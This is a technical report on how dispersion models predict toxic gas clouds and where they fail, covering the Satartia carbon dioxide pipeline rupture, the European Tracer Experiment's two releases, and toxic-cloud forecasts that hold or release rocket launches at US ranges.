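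The forecast got the direction right but showed little else about the danger. The rings on its chart were 10 km apart and Satartia was less than 2 km from the rupture, so responders could not tell from it how far the dangerous part of the cloud would extend. The direction came from atmospheric data, and the wind that evening happened to blow roughly downhill. If a light wind had blown east, a forecast based on wind alone would have pointed away from the town, but the gas might still have flowed downhill into it.

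Live forecasts also depend on what people know during an emergency. This forecast required the type of gas, and responders had assumed the wrong gas for their first 15 minutes. Forecasting concentrations would also have required the size of the release. Denbury's first estimate, two hours after the rupture, was 222 barrels, less than 1% of the figure it later reported.

A live forecast could not have replaced the buffer zone. A forecast covers one evening's weather, but nobody knows when a pipe will break, so the zone has to cover every place that gas could reach in any weather. Only a zone drawn beforehand can determine which residents learn about the pipeline and which fire crews train for a release. If the zone includes a town unnecessarily, the operator only has to send out some leaflets and perhaps hold an occasional drill, so it could have drawn the zone with a wide margin.

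In November 2019 the county's responders practised for a rail accident, without Denbury, and they believed that this prepared them for the rupture. A drill for a carbon dioxide release would probably have helped, and might have spared them the search for chlorine.

### Why the zone was too small

PHMSA lists the dispersion model's underestimate among the factors that contributed to the accident. Its investigators did not name the program used to calculate the 2011 radius, state the weather and release rate it assumed, explain how it treated hills, or describe any validation of it. The Mississippi State Fire Academy fact sheet *CO2 Pipeline Incident Near Satartia, MS* (2026) calls the work "industry-standard dispersion analysis". Even if that description is accurate, it shows only that other companies used similar methods, not that anyone had tested this one for heavy gas on a hillside.

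The bad assumption was most likely that the ground was flat. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Consequence Analysis of the Satartia Carbon Dioxide Release* (2025) concludes that the steep terrain channelled the vapour into the town and was a major cause of the danger. It also finds that integral models on flat terrain significantly underestimate the exposure. An integral model assumes a shape for the cloud and calculates how the cloud's size and average properties change along its path. Such a model may accurately describe how a dense gas spreads on level ground but fail to predict that the gas will reach a town at the bottom of a hill. Checking that the model's inputs are within range would not reveal this problem, because the hill is not an input.

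The same analysis calls the release unusual because of the "unfortunate location" of the break. According to the fact sheet, a "perfect storm" of temperature, humidity, light winds, topography and time of day was to blame. In the presentation *Introductory Remarks and Review of Satartia Incident*, Kieba (2023), an official of the regulator, reported an atmospheric inversion and called the cold, windless conditions "unique".

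These descriptions make the accident sound harder to foresee than it was. The hill was already there when the contractor calculated the radius, and calm air is common, occurring in 5 to 20% of hours in the estimates that followed Buncefield. The location of the break was also partly foreseeable. Landslides happen on steep ground, where heavy gas runs downhill, so a landslide is likely to break a pipe where a flat-ground model is least reliable. Denbury's staff told investigators that they dealt with two or three land movements a year along this pipeline. The AIChE analysis itself recommends considering topography when choosing a route, especially above a community, and avoiding ground that is likely to move.

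A detailed simulation supports the view that dangerous concentrations of carbon dioxide reached the town. *CFD Simulation Models and Diffusion Models for Predicting Carbon Dioxide Plumes* (2024) uses computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which divides the air into small cells and solves the equations for mass, momentum and energy in each, so it can account for hills and for winds that vary from place to place. The researchers tested their method against experimental releases, where it did better than a simple dispersion model, and then applied it to Satartia. They calculated an average concentration of about 5% in the town, above the level that US authorities consider immediately dangerous.

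The paper reports "excellent agreement" between this result and the casualties. One person was unconscious for about 45 minutes 0.6 miles from the rupture, and others lost consciousness in the centre of town and about 1.2 miles away. These casualties are good evidence that a harmful cloud travelled that far. The agreement is a weak test of the 5% figure, because people can pass out over a range of concentrations and the researchers knew where the casualties had been before they ran the simulation.

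The researchers also cite an earlier carbon dioxide test on flat ground, which suggests that the hill may not have been the only problem. In that test, PHAST, the program that failed for Jaipur, reportedly underpredicted the concentration at 640 m by 393%. A prediction cannot fall short by more than 100% of the measurement, so the figure presumably means that the measured concentration was about five times the predicted one. Nothing in the investigation connects PHAST with Denbury's radius, but the test shows that a simple model can be badly wrong about carbon dioxide even on flat ground.

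The remedy depends on how much each cause contributed. Terrain does not change from day to day, so an operator can build it into a zone once, with CFD if necessary. The researchers recommend running CFD in advance like this because it usually takes too long to run during an emergency. Weather varies, so the operator has to choose which conditions the zone should cover. If the 2011 contractor assumed an ordinary breeze, the zone could have been too small for a calm night even if it had accounted for the hill.

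### How an operator draws the zone now

Summit's filing describes a recent calculation under the same federal rules. Its consultant used CANARY, a commercial program whose developers had compared its jet and heavy gas calculations with field tests. The consultant modelled a complete pipe break in only one set of weather conditions, stability class E and South Dakota's average wind speed of 11 mph (4.9 m/s). Summit concluded that 6.2% of its route in the state could affect a high consequence area.

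Some of the modelling choices are cautious. The consultant modelled the gas escaping at 19 degrees above the horizontal, the angle that gave the longest distances in a study by HSE. In a separate step, Summit also modelled the effect of terrain, which a flat-ground radius leaves out. The choice of weather conditions is harder to defend because, according to the filing, gas can travel further in low wind and in stability class F. An average wind is reasonable for estimating a typical release, but a pipe can also break during the many hours that are calmer than average.

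Summit says that modelling the release at ground level is another cautious choice, because a crater would throw gas upwards and help it disperse. At Satartia, however, the crater also held gas that later crossed the hill.

The filing also cites federal data that list two carbon dioxide pipeline ruptures between 2010 and 2024 as causing no injuries, but the federal accident form covers only injuries that require a hospital stay. Denbury answered "No" to the injury question for Satartia, although 45 people had gone to hospital. Anyone who checks a model's safety record against such forms could count a missed hazard as a success.

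### Proposed changes to the rules

In January 2025, shortly before a change of administration, the regulator proposed stricter standards. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025) cites lessons from Satartia and would have introduced an emergency planning zone for carbon dioxide pipelines and specific requirements for vapour dispersion modelling. Great Plains Institute's *PHMSA Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Enhance Safety of Carbon Dioxide* (2025) notes that by 23 January the proposal was no longer online and had not appeared in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. An unnamed federal official, cited in Our Tupelo's *Trump withdraws new pipeline rules inspired by CO2 leaks in Mississippi, Louisiana*, said the agency had withdrawn it under an order that froze pending regulations.

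In April 2026, the regulator, PHMSA, issued a much narrower rule. *Pipeline Safety* (2026) corrects and clarifies existing guidance on how operators manage the integrity of hazardous liquid and carbon dioxide pipelines.

Congress has considered ordering a new rule. In September 2025 a House committee unanimously approved a pipeline safety bill and rejected an amendment that would have removed its carbon dioxide provisions (Portuondo, 2025, *Panel clears PHMSA bill with provisions for CO2, hydrogen pipelines*). A Senate bill would go further on modelling. According to a summary by the Carbon Capture Coalition (2025), an industry group, it would require final rules within two years of becoming law, including rules on using dispersion modelling to identify high consequence areas. But requiring a model would not be enough to prevent another Satartia if operators could comply with a calculation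 that assumes flat ground and average wind.

Campaigners have objected that such bills leave too much to the regulator. Food & Water Watch's July statement, *Groups to Congress Strengthen Pipeline Safety Protections* (2026), argues that ordering the regulator to write rules could leave the same gaps unless Congress also sets minimum requirements. It asks Congress to require plume modelling and to make operators disclose enough of the results for emergency planning. The bills were still pending then, so operators continued to draw their zones under the existing rules.

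## The European Tracer Experiment: one release predicted, the next one missed

In the autumn of 1994, researchers in the European Tracer Experiment (ETEX) twice released a harmless gas in Brittany and tracked it across Europe, while modelling teams forecast where it would go. Some of the models followed the first cloud well, but three weeks later all of them got the second wrong. ETEX had samplers ready at 168 weather stations, whereas at Satartia nobody measured the gas until more than three hours after the rupture. The experiment therefore shows in unusual detail how a large set of models behaves when the weather changes.

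### A rehearsal for the next Chernobyl

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, many countries set up models to forecast where radioactive material would drift. *SMI contribution to ETEX project* (Schneiter, 1996), a report by the Swiss weather service, explains why the Chernobyl data could not fully test these models. Nobody knew exactly how much the reactor had released, and a calculation made years later does not show whether a team can deliver a forecast in time. The European Commission, the World Meteorological Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency therefore sponsored an experiment with a known release.

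The tracers were released at Monterfil, near Rennes. They were perfluorocarbons, which do not react or settle out of the air, so a wrong forecast had to come from errors in how a model moved and diluted the gas. Rain washes out much radioactive dust, but the experiment could not test that effect. Each station took a sample every three hours for three days.

*The European Tracer Experiment ETEX* (Graziani, Klug and Mosca, 1998) reports that 24 institutions ran 28 models. Such models are more elaborate than the Gaussian plume. Many follow puffs or particles of gas through forecast winds, which can change along the way. Participants heard about the first release an hour before it began and had to fax maps predicting the cloud 24, 36 and 48 hours ahead. They then updated their predictions every 12 hours as new weather data came in.

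The organisers waited for weather that would carry the tracer over the stations. This made sense for an expensive experiment, but it ruled out some conditions, such as calm air, in advance.

### The two releases

The first release began on 23 October, well behind a cold front. A steady westerly wind carried the tracer across Germany into eastern Europe, and the stations recorded a well-defined plume. The second began on 14 November in rain and a strong south-westerly wind. A cold front crossed the site at about the time the release ended, in the early hours of the 15th. Until then the wind direction had hardly changed, so conditions at the site had looked at least as suitable as in October.

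Masters and Kienzle, in *Evaluation of the Global Atmospheric Multi-Layer Transport (GAMUT) Model*, report that a coherent plume was hard to make out in the second set of samples. The cloud seemed to have broken into several parts, and much of it seemed to have risen above the ground.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, scored the forecasts. *Probing ETEX-II data set with inverse modelling* (Krysta, Bocquet and Brandt, 2008) collects the JRC's findings on both releases. One score measures overlap by dividing the area where both the model and the measurements show tracer by the area where either does. If the modelled and measured areas are equal in size, a score of 40% means that they share 57% of each area, and a score of 20% means that they share a third.

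| | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 23 October 1994 | 14 November 1994 |
| Tracer released | 340 kg | 480 or 490 kg (accounts differ) |
| Weather | Steady westerly wind behind a cold front | Strong south-westerly wind and rain, then a cold front |
| Samples with elevated tracer | 32% | 13% |
| Models with an overlap of 40% or more after 24 hours | 4 of 28 | 1 of 28 |

Half the models scored above 20% on the second release. These overlap scores alone would hardly justify calling the first release a success and the second a failure, since 24 of the 28 models scored below 40% even on the first release, in October. Graziani and colleagues judged that only seven or eight models reproduced the first cloud's movement well between 24 and 60 hours, and they found large errors at individual places. For instance, the Swiss team's model, which used the wind at a single height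 of about 1,500 m, indicated that the first cloud might reach northern Switzerland. The samplers there detected no tracer, probably because the wind near the ground blew from the south-west and carried it past to the north.

The two releases differed more clearly in how well the models predicted concentrations. For the first, a later JRC evaluation found "satisfactory agreement" with the measurements for almost all the models. For the second, every model significantly overpredicted ground-level concentrations from 12 hours after the start. Krysta and colleagues cite an estimate that the models overpredicted by about a factor of ten overall.

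Besides overpredicting, which leads to false alarms in an emergency, the models sent part of the cloud the wrong way. *Can dispersion model predictions be improved by increasing the temporal and spatial resolution* (Davis and Dacre, 2009) describes how tracer released behind the front travelled more slowly and towards the east-south-east, while the models moved the whole cloud together. In a real accident, people under the slower part could have heard that the danger had passed.

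### What went wrong in November

The JRC's final report attributed the missed prediction to the complexity of the weather. Davis and Dacre tested whether the weather data had been too coarse. The original forecasts used data at three-hour intervals on a grid of about 50 km, which blurs the abrupt change of wind at a front. They simulated the release again with the British weather service's dispersion model and data on a 12 km grid. Between 24 and 48 hours after the start, the predicted concentration pattern matched the measurements significantly better. Updating the fine-grid weather every hour also reduced the overprediction, because the model now lifted more of the tracer at the front. In the first 24 hours, however, the model still predicted too much tracer at nearly every station.

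The wind shift at the site can explain only part of the error. Krysta and colleagues put the front's passage less than an hour before the end of the nearly 12-hour release, so less than a tenth of the tracer was emitted after it passed. A tenfold overprediction means something must have removed tracer from the air near the ground along most of the plume.

Dacre (2010), in *Evaluating the ability of a numerical weather prediction model to forecast tracer concentrations*, identified a likely mechanism. In a detailed simulation, a warm conveyor belt (a broad stream of air that rises ahead of a cold front) carried large amounts of tracer up to 4 km over 36 hours, and convection took some as high as 8 km. Shifting the front by one hour relative to the release changed the predicted concentrations by about as much as the concentrations themselves. Published accounts differ on when the front passed,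 and Masters and Kienzle place it just after the release ended.

Checking the wind data would not have exposed the problem. Koffi, Nodop and Benech (1998) compared the winds calculated by the European weather centre, ECMWF, with the tracks of balloons that drifted from the release site. The match was very good in October and excellent in November, when every dispersion model failed. They suspected that the data missed vertical motions, but the balloons could not confirm or rule this out. The balloons also sampled little of the difficult weather. According to Schneiter, the Swiss team launched four in November. Two travelled more than 150 km, but both went up at least six hours before the front arrived. The last one took off in the rain, failed to climb and covered 7 km.

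Krysta and colleagues argue instead that the measurements were wrong. They calculated the release that would best explain the samples. This gave 336 to 344 kg for October, almost exactly the true amount, but only 73 of the 490 kg released in November, as if something had diluted every sample about sevenfold. They also point out that some stations recorded the cloud passing twice while a neighbouring station missed the second peak, that aircraft detected no sign of a broken plume, and that an unknown compound repeatedly poisoned the catalyst in the laboratory instruments. They add that if fronts removed this much gas from the lowest air, everyday pollution forecasts would often be ten times too high, which they are not.

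The case for lofting seems stronger, although it rests on simulations. Krysta and colleagues' transport model did not represent convection, and they concede that it could not recover tracer that large-scale motions had lifted out of reach. Schneiter gives the aircraft's sampling heights as 300 to 1,200 m, far below the 4 km in Dacre's simulation. The comparison with everyday pollution is also loose, because that pollution comes from sources spread over a continent, whereas this plume may have travelled along the front for hours. Still, nobody has ruled out faulty samples, which could account for some of the missing tracer.

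### Why agreement between the models was weak evidence

In November all 28 models kept the cloud in one piece and put too much of it at the ground. Their agreement was not a good reason to trust the forecast, because the models differed in many details but all used weather data too coarse to resolve a front. Data from different suppliers had the same limitation. The Swiss forecasts used ECMWF data and the British model used the British weather service's own, and both sets of data had grids of 50 km or more.

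Agreement is good evidence only if wrong models would probably have disagreed. Models that all leave out the same process will agree whether or not the process matters that day. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can cost. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then the average of n models is only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, 28 models count as 28. With a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), they count as 1.9, and adding a thousand more would never bring the total above two. The same applies to a group of AI classifiers built on the same training data. Disagreement within such a group can be a useful warning, but its absence is much less informative.

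*Multi-model ENSEMBLE Analysis of the ETEX-2 Experiment* (2009) describes how researchers combined the ETEX forecasts by taking the median of many models' predictions at each point. For the first release, the median performed better than any individual model. For the second, the researchers could draw no clear conclusion, though they still considered the median a useful compromise in an emergency. Taking the median discards the odd model that goes badly wrong, but it cannot correct an error that most of the models make, such as predicting too much.

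### The release that dropped out of the record

Most later evaluations use only the first release. NOAA's Air Resources Laboratory (ARL) keeps a standard archive of tracer experiments and uses it to test its widely used model, HYSPLIT. ARL's *HYSPLIT Verification Results Using DATEM* notes that ETEX had two releases but names the first as the primary set for evaluation. ARL's *European Tracer EXperiment (ETEX) Information* page describes the whole experiment as "a single 12-hour perfluorocarbon release" in October, although the only reference it gives is the JRC's report on the second release.

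Other groups also concentrated on the October release. Platt, Warner and Heagy scored 46 sets of predictions in *Application of user-oriented MOE to transport and dispersion model predictions of ETEX* and used the name ETEX for that release alone. Galmarini, Bianconi and colleagues (2004) used the same release to measure how much an ensemble of models improves on a single one. Masters and Kienzle ran their model on both releases but analysed only the first in detail. Their best versions had a bias of 10 to 17% and an overlap of 40 to 50% in a steady westerly wind.

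The choice of release matters most when the model is meant for emergencies. Quélo, Groëll and Tombette (2010), in *Qualification of a long-range transport model of radionuclides in an emergency context*, tested the French nuclear safety institute's model on the first release, paying particular attention to when the cloud would arrive, and found its behaviour satisfactory for crisis management. On their poster, they added that the release was "an ideal case", because the source and the weather were well known, and that a real accident might be different. That caveat is accurate, but testing the model on the second release could have helped to show how different a real accident might be.

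Some researchers kept working on the harder second release. Bastrup-Birk, Brandt and Zlatev (1999), in *Modelling Atmospheric Transport, Dispersion and Deposition on Short and Long Range*, validated a Danish model against both releases and Chernobyl. Bellasio, Bianconi and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation of the second ETEX release in the proximity of the source*, used more detailed local winds and reproduced some of the second cloud's unusual features. But when Davis and Dacre looked for published scores to compare with their own, they found many for the first release and no comparable ones for the second.

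### Whether it was right to leave it out

Masters and Kienzle gave their reasons openly: few samples contained tracer, the levels were low even in France, no coherent plume emerged, and the models in the real-time exercise had generally done poorly. The first three reasons have some merit. When a cloud is narrow and stations are far apart, a small error in wind direction can give a good forecast a very poor score. If Krysta and colleagues are right about the samples, scoring against them could even penalise a correct model.

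The fourth reason is circular, because a test set that leaves out the cases models predict poorly will make the models look good. The signal was also less scarce than the defence implies. The second release produced 476 measurements above zero, about half as many as the first, and Davis and Dacre could use them to tell better forecasts from worse ones with only about 20 stations at a time. Low readings are informative too. If a model predicts a high concentration at a station and the sampler measures almost nothing, we can score that error without identifying a plume.

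Evaluators could have published both results, with a warning about the quality of the second set of samples. Failing that, they could have excluded the second release because the weather map showed a front, and limited their claims to weather without fronts. Developers of AI gates face a similar choice when reviewers cannot agree whether a recorded action was dangerous. Dropping such cases makes the scores cleaner but may also remove those the gate is most likely to get wrong.

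How much the omission matters depends on what else a model has been tested on. HYSPLIT has been tested on several other experiments, and its score on the first ETEX release is the third lowest of the nine that ARL lists, so that release was not an easy test. One of the others, the Across North America Tracer Experiment of 1987, released tracer from two sites every two and a half days for nearly three months. Because the timetable was fixed, the organisers could not choose the weather or avoid fronts.

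## Rocket launches held or released on a toxic cloud forecast

Like the organisers of ETEX, a launch range can wait for suitable weather. US ranges hold a launch, or a transfer of propellant, when a model predicts that a toxic cloud would put too many people at risk. Each forecast is made for a single operation and serves as a gate, determining within hours whether the operation goes ahead.

Large rockets may carry toxic propellants, and solid-fuel boosters release hydrogen chloride even in a normal launch. On 18 April 1986, a Titan 34D exploded about 250 m above its pad at Vandenberg, a military launch base on the Californian coast. The rocket was carrying more than 100 tonnes of nitrogen tetroxide, whose vapour breaks down into toxic nitrogen dioxide. Abernathy (1998) reports in *Titan 34D-9 Abort Cloud Measurements* that the base hospital treated 74 people for exposure to the cloud and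 kept three overnight. The cloud also reached 20 civilians at a ranch.

### An equation fitted to sea breezes

Ranges treat a leak of unburnt propellant (a cold spill) separately from the hot cloud of a launch or an explosion. For cold spills, Cape Canaveral in Florida long relied on the Ocean Breeze/Dry Gulch equation, or OB/DG, which dates from 1963:

C/Q = 0.00211 (ΔT + 10)^4.33 / (x^1.96 σθ^0.506)

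- C (here the peak concentration) and Q have the same units as in the Gaussian plume formula, and x is the distance downwind in metres.
- ΔT is the temperature at 54 feet minus the temperature at 6 feet, in degrees Fahrenheit. It is negative on a sunny day and positive in an inversion.
- σθ ("sigma theta") is the standard deviation of the wind direction, in degrees.

The exponents are the values that best fitted a set of tracer measurements, rather than values derived from a theory of how gas spreads. Range staff solve the equation for the distance at which the concentration falls to a safety limit. They then draw a wedge of that length, with an angle of four times σθ.

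For the leak of 100 g/s and the limit of 10 mg/m³ used earlier for the Gaussian plume, the equation gives a hazard distance of about 260 m on a sunny day with a ΔT of −2 and a σθ of 10. On a clear night with a ΔT of 5 and a σθ of 5, it gives about 1,240 m. The equation does not include wind speed, so it gives an ordinary-looking distance even in a dead calm.

The measurements came from Project Prairie Grass and from two coastal campaigns, Ocean Breeze at Cape Canaveral and Dry Gulch at Vandenberg. Boyd, Fitzpatrick and colleagues report in *Ensuring Environmental Safety for Space Launch* that the Ocean Breeze team worked mostly in the daytime, in unstable air blowing in from the sea, and sampled only out to about 5 km. Those trials therefore give little support to the night-time figure of 1,240 m. The main argument for OB/DG was that some of its data came from the Cape itself. Boyd and colleagues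 consider this reliance on trial data its main weakness too, because the statistics hold only for conditions like those in the trials.

The range had plenty of warning about these limits. *Final Report on the Evaluation of the Emergency Response Dose Assessment System* (Evans, Lambert and colleagues, 1996) collects three earlier reviews. A 1983 review found that OB/DG underestimated the hazard distance over smooth ground in very stable air. A 1984 review noted that the model was unsuitable for heavy gases and ignored the height of any inversion, which could greatly extend the danger from a large spill. In 1993 NOAA reviewers called it obsolete but agreed that it did quite well in weather like that of the trials. OB/DG was still the Air Force's certified model for spills at the Cape in 1996, and was one of two models in use there in 2005.

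### A model for hot clouds

Both ranges used the Rocket Exhaust Effluent Diffusion Model (REEDM) for launches and explosions. The model first estimates how much heat and gas the rocket releases. It uses this estimate and a balloon measurement of the atmosphere to calculate how high the hot cloud rises before it levels off. It then moves the cloud with one average wind and spreads it with Gaussian formulas to predict how much gas reaches the ground.

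When the wind changes with height, the forecast depends on which heights are averaged. Burel (1995), in *Atmospheric Transport and Diffusion Modeling of Rocket Exhaust*, explains that REEDM averaged the weather over the whole mixing layer, including heights that had no effect on the gas. Burel rewrote the program to leave those heights out, which changed the predicted peak concentrations and doses by statistically significant amounts, but perhaps not by enough to matter to a launch safety officer.

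A NOAA study of the same period judged REEDM's basic approach sound but its treatment of vertical changes in wind too simple. It also noted that the program tended to ignore inversions near the ground because they barely affect a rising hot cloud. However, they do affect the turbulence that brings gas back down. Boyd and colleagues report that a 1990s version corrected the wind problem, but the inversion problem was left to a replacement model that was still under evaluation in 2005.

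### The rules at Vandenberg

*Toxic Hazard Assessments* (2021), an instruction from Space Launch Delta 30, the US Space Force unit that runs Vandenberg, defines three zones by concentration. For nitrogen dioxide, Zone 1 starts at 1 part per million (ppm), which may affect people with asthma or other lung disease. Zone 2 starts at 6 ppm, where most people could have short-term symptoms without lasting harm. Zone 3 starts at 15 ppm, and anyone who stays there must have breathing equipment within reach.

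The rules for the two kinds of operation differ:

| | Propellant transfer (cold spill) | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 150 minutes before the start | 105 minutes before liftoff |
| Later forecasts | When the weather or possible spill changes, and at least every 90 minutes | 45 minutes before liftoff, then with the weather at liftoff |
| Hold if | Zone 2 reaches, or is forecast to reach, the base's built-up area, land outside the base or an offshore oil platform | Toxic risk exceeds 30 in a million, or total risk exceeds 100 in a million |
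| Who decides | The base commander or a delegate may accept the risk | The launch decision authority, on the safety office's recommendation |

The launch limits apply to the expected number of casualties, and the total includes blast and falling debris. Suppose, for illustration, that a rocket had a 1% chance of an explosion that released a toxic cloud, and that nothing else added to the toxic risk. The limit of 30 in a million would then allow an average of 0.003 casualties per explosion. A launch could meet that limit even if a rare explosion hurt several people, as long as nearly all such explosions hurt nobody.

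A forecast zone for a propellant transfer is valid for at most two hours. If those two hours run from the time of issue, a zone delivered 150 minutes before the transfer expires 30 minutes before it starts. The 90-minute rule requires staff to replace that first forecast. If a new zone reaches a protected area during the transfer, the crew must stop at a safe point or get the commander to accept the risk. After an actual release, updates must come at least every 15 minutes.

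The instruction also limits its lookup tables of hazard distances to credible spills of one or five gallons of particular propellants. For any other propellant or amount, the user has to contact the safety office at least 30 days ahead instead of extrapolating from the tables.

These rules keep the inputs current and the spill within the range of the tables, but they do not establish that a model works in that day's weather. Hourly wind readings do not correct a program that represents the wind badly. Before accepting a risk, the commander must hear about the operation, the safety controls, the forecast zones, the people in danger, the emergency procedures, the effect of a hold on the mission and the longer-range weather forecast. The list does not include how reliable the zone forecast is in such weather, so a commander could accept the stated risk without learning that the estimate was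 poor.

### A cloud that rose twice as high as predicted

The clearest comparison of REEDM with a real cloud comes from a Titan IV launch from Cape Canaveral on 14 May 1995. The Aerospace Corporation's *Ground Cloud Dispersion Measurements During the Titan IV Mission #K23* (1996) describes how a team filmed the exhaust cloud from three sites and triangulated its position. REEDM had predicted that the centre of the cloud would level off at 788 m after about five minutes, but it levelled off at about 1,640 m after about 11 minutes. The cloud's direction of travel was much closer to the forecast.

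Abernathy's measurements of the 1986 explosion suggest why REEDM's modelled cloud stopped rising too soon. A rising cloud draws in cool air, which widens it, cools it and eventually stops its rise. REEDM assumed by default that the cloud's radius grew by 0.64 m for every metre it rose, but films of the 1986 cloud gave 0.35 m, and ordinary launch clouds gave similar values. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the modelled cloud would have roughly six times the volume of the real one at the same height, because it had mixed with far more cool air.

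This error probably causes false alarms more often than missed hazards, because a cloud that stays low usually leaves more gas at ground level. Abernathy expected correcting the value to allow more launches without harming public safety. But the height also determines which wind carries the cloud. On 14 May the wind came from the south-west at the bottom of the cloud and from slightly north of west at the top. The main cloud went north-east and exhaust from above 2,000 m broke away to the south-east, both out to sea. If the wind at 1,600 m blew towards a town and the wind at 800 m blew away from it, the same error could allow a dangerous launch.

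The test did not cover the concentration on the ground, which matters most for the gate. REEDM had predicted that a low inversion would keep the gas from coming back down. Because the forecast wind was offshore, the team did not set out its distant ground samplers, and only samplers close to the pad responded. An aircraft 16 km away found 0.1 to 0.5 ppm of hydrogen chloride at 400 m, the lowest it flew. According to the Aerospace Corporation, REEDM had at that time "never been fully validated".

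REEDM did better on a Titan IV launch a year earlier, on 3 May 1994. Evans and colleagues gave it winds from a regional weather model, and it placed the centre of the cloud at 930 m. Cameras showed that the real cloud settled between about 900 and 1,300 m. HYPACT, a program that tracks thousands of simulated particles, then predicted nearly the right path for the cloud, though too far west. The same combination of models produced clouds that overlapped the acid deposits on vegetation after four of five space shuttle launches, and for the fifth the prediction was within 35 degrees. Evans and colleagues made these comparisons after the launches, and the vegetation surveys could confirm where the gas had gone but not its concentration.

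### The nitrogen tetroxide leak of August 1994

At 10:26 a.m. on 20 August 1994, a pipeline broke at one of the Cape's Titan launch complexes and released 200 to 400 gallons of nitrogen tetroxide. The air was almost still, and a sea breeze was just beginning. Two and a half hours earlier, every tower in the range's network had measured a wind below 1.5 m/s. Witnesses saw a brownish-orange cloud drift slightly west, rise, and then move north and offshore over the next hour or two.

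Evans and colleagues later simulated the leak with HYPACT and the regional weather model. The simulated cloud went south and stayed below 100 m for the first hour, then turned south-west and inland. Both the direction and the height were wrong. The weather model divided the area into squares 3 km wide, and the launch complex stood on a strip of land so narrow that the model treated its square as mostly water. The model therefore did not simulate the air rising from the sun-warmed land.

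The researchers then moved the simulated leak 10 km south, to a square that the model treated as solid land. This time the simulated cloud rose to more than 600 m and moved north, as the real one had. In their summary, they wrote that the system "did very well" with this change. The second run is good evidence for their diagnosis, but not for the system's ability to forecast, because they chose the new location after they knew where the cloud had gone. In an emergency, the operators would have had only the first map, which showed the gas in the wrong direction even though the program was far more elaborate than OB/DG.

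### The Delta II explosion

On 17 January 1997 a Delta II rocket exploded over the water 12.5 seconds after it left Cape Canaveral. *Delta II Explosion Plume Analysis at Cape Canaveral, FL* (Evans and Case, 2001) reports that the explosion made two clouds, which weather radar tracked for almost four hours. *Modeling the Wind-Fields of Accidental Releases by Mesoscale Forecasting* (Albritton, Lee and colleagues, 1997) attributes the plume's complicated shape to a strong change of wind direction with height. A single average wind cannot represent that change, and some of the higher parts of the plume moved back over land.

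Albritton and colleagues tested whether a regional weather forecast could have supplied better wind data. They ran the forecast after the accident, using global data from midnight, more than 16 hours before the explosion. The forecast agreed well with the winds the range's instruments had recorded, and a dispersion model produced similar plumes from the forecast and measured winds. This supports the wind forecast but does not test the dispersion model, because both sets of plumes came from the same model.

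One day's good forecast is also weak evidence about other days. When Evans and Case assessed the Cape's own regional model over a longer period, its wind directions had a typical error of 40 degrees after two hours, and 60 degrees in light winds at night and in the early morning. At 10 km from the source, an error of 40 degrees puts the predicted cloud about 7 km from its true position. But the model detected 98% of sea breezes, so its reliability depended heavily on the kind of weather.

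### The profiler that disagreed

The staff at Cape Canaveral used wind measurements as well as models. *Boundary Layer Influences on Forecasting Toxic Corridors at the Eastern Range*, by Boyd, Harms and colleagues, describes the countdown to another Titan IV launch on 27 February 2001. The staff had four wind profilers, which are radars that point upwards and measure the wind at many heights. That morning, winds near the coast indicated that a toxic cloud would move north-west if the rocket exploded at the planned launch time of about 14:00.

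By 13:03 three of the profilers showed easterly and south-easterly winds near the ground, but the northernmost showed a north-easterly wind. This was unusual for the time of day and could have been a fault, so the staff checked other data. The reading turned out to be correct. A satellite image showed low cloud and fog coming ashore from the north-east where that profiler stood, and the temperature near the launch pad fell between 13:00 and 15:00, when it would normally rise.

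Technical problems had delayed the launch, so the staff made a new forecast for 16:00, in which the cloud moved south-west. In the last forecast, for 16:20, it moved just south of west, with a peak of 3 ppm of nitrogen dioxide 10 km from the pad. The predicted direction had turned by nearly 60 degrees since the morning. If the staff had taken the median of the four profilers, as the ETEX researchers did with their models, they would have discarded the only reading that showed the change coming from the north.

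Boyd and colleagues believe that without the profilers, the north-westerly forecast would probably have persisted. The range's weather balloons were launched about once an hour from a single site about 10 km from the pad, so they could not show how the wind varied from place to place. Boyd and colleagues also say the profilers spared some people an unnecessary evacuation. These are the judgements of the staff who ran the system, and the rocket flew normally, so nobody could check the final forecast against a real toxic cloud. The episode is still a good example of how to treat a sensor that disagrees with the rest, because the staff found out why it differed before deciding what to do with its reading.

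### What delays cost

False alarms at a launch range are expensive. In 1994 the Air Force decided that nobody outside a base should breathe more than 1 ppm of hydrogen chloride. That November it delayed a Peacekeeper missile launch several times and then postponed it, because REEDM predicted a higher concentration in a nearby town. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Exposure-Response Functions for Rocket-Emission Toxicants* (1998) puts the cost of the postponement at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Air Force then estimated that the limit had cut the chance of launching on schedule from nearly 100% to about 27%.

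Much of this came from the threshold rather than the model. The 1 ppm figure was a guideline for average exposure over an hour, but the Air Force applied it as a limit on the concentration at any moment. A cloud that passes over a town in ten minutes at 6 ppm gives an hourly average of 1 ppm, so it would meet the guideline but reach six times the Air Force's limit. In the 2021 Vandenberg rules, which draw on a later panel of toxicologists, the lowest zone for hydrogen chloride begins at 4 ppm.

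The Air Force also changed what the gate measured. A newer program, LATRA, simulates many launches with different failures and weather, and estimates how many people each would harm. A small chance of a mild exposure no longer has to stop a launch by itself. This handles uncertain weather better than a single forecast. But LATRA uses a version of REEDM to calculate the concentrations, so all its runs can share an error, as the ETEX models did.

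Forecasts for cold spills also caused delays. OB/DG assumes that a leak continues indefinitely, so it can overstate how far a short one would reach. Evans and colleagues found that for brief spills, the newer programs would have made it easier to go ahead with work in 19 of 29 cases. For continuous leaks, they helped in only two cases. The researchers had no tracer measurements for comparison, so they could not show that the additional work would have been safe.

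### What protected people when the forecast was wrong

The most dependable precautions still work if the cloud rises higher than forecast or moves in a different direction. At Vandenberg, planners assume the worst credible spill, keep everyone but essential workers out of Zone 3 and give those workers breathing equipment. Cape Canaveral moves its staff away or puts them in approved shelters. Its agreement with the surrounding county assumes that some residents will not take shelter when told to, which leaves a margin for failed warnings.

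Advance planning also saves time. If propellant escapes at Vandenberg, the forecast zone immediately becomes the emergency zone until better information arrives. Unlike the responders at Satartia, the crew already knows the chemical, the largest likely spill and the evacuation routes. People could still evacuate the wrong way if the forecast is poor, so the 15-minute updates matter most in light or shifting winds.

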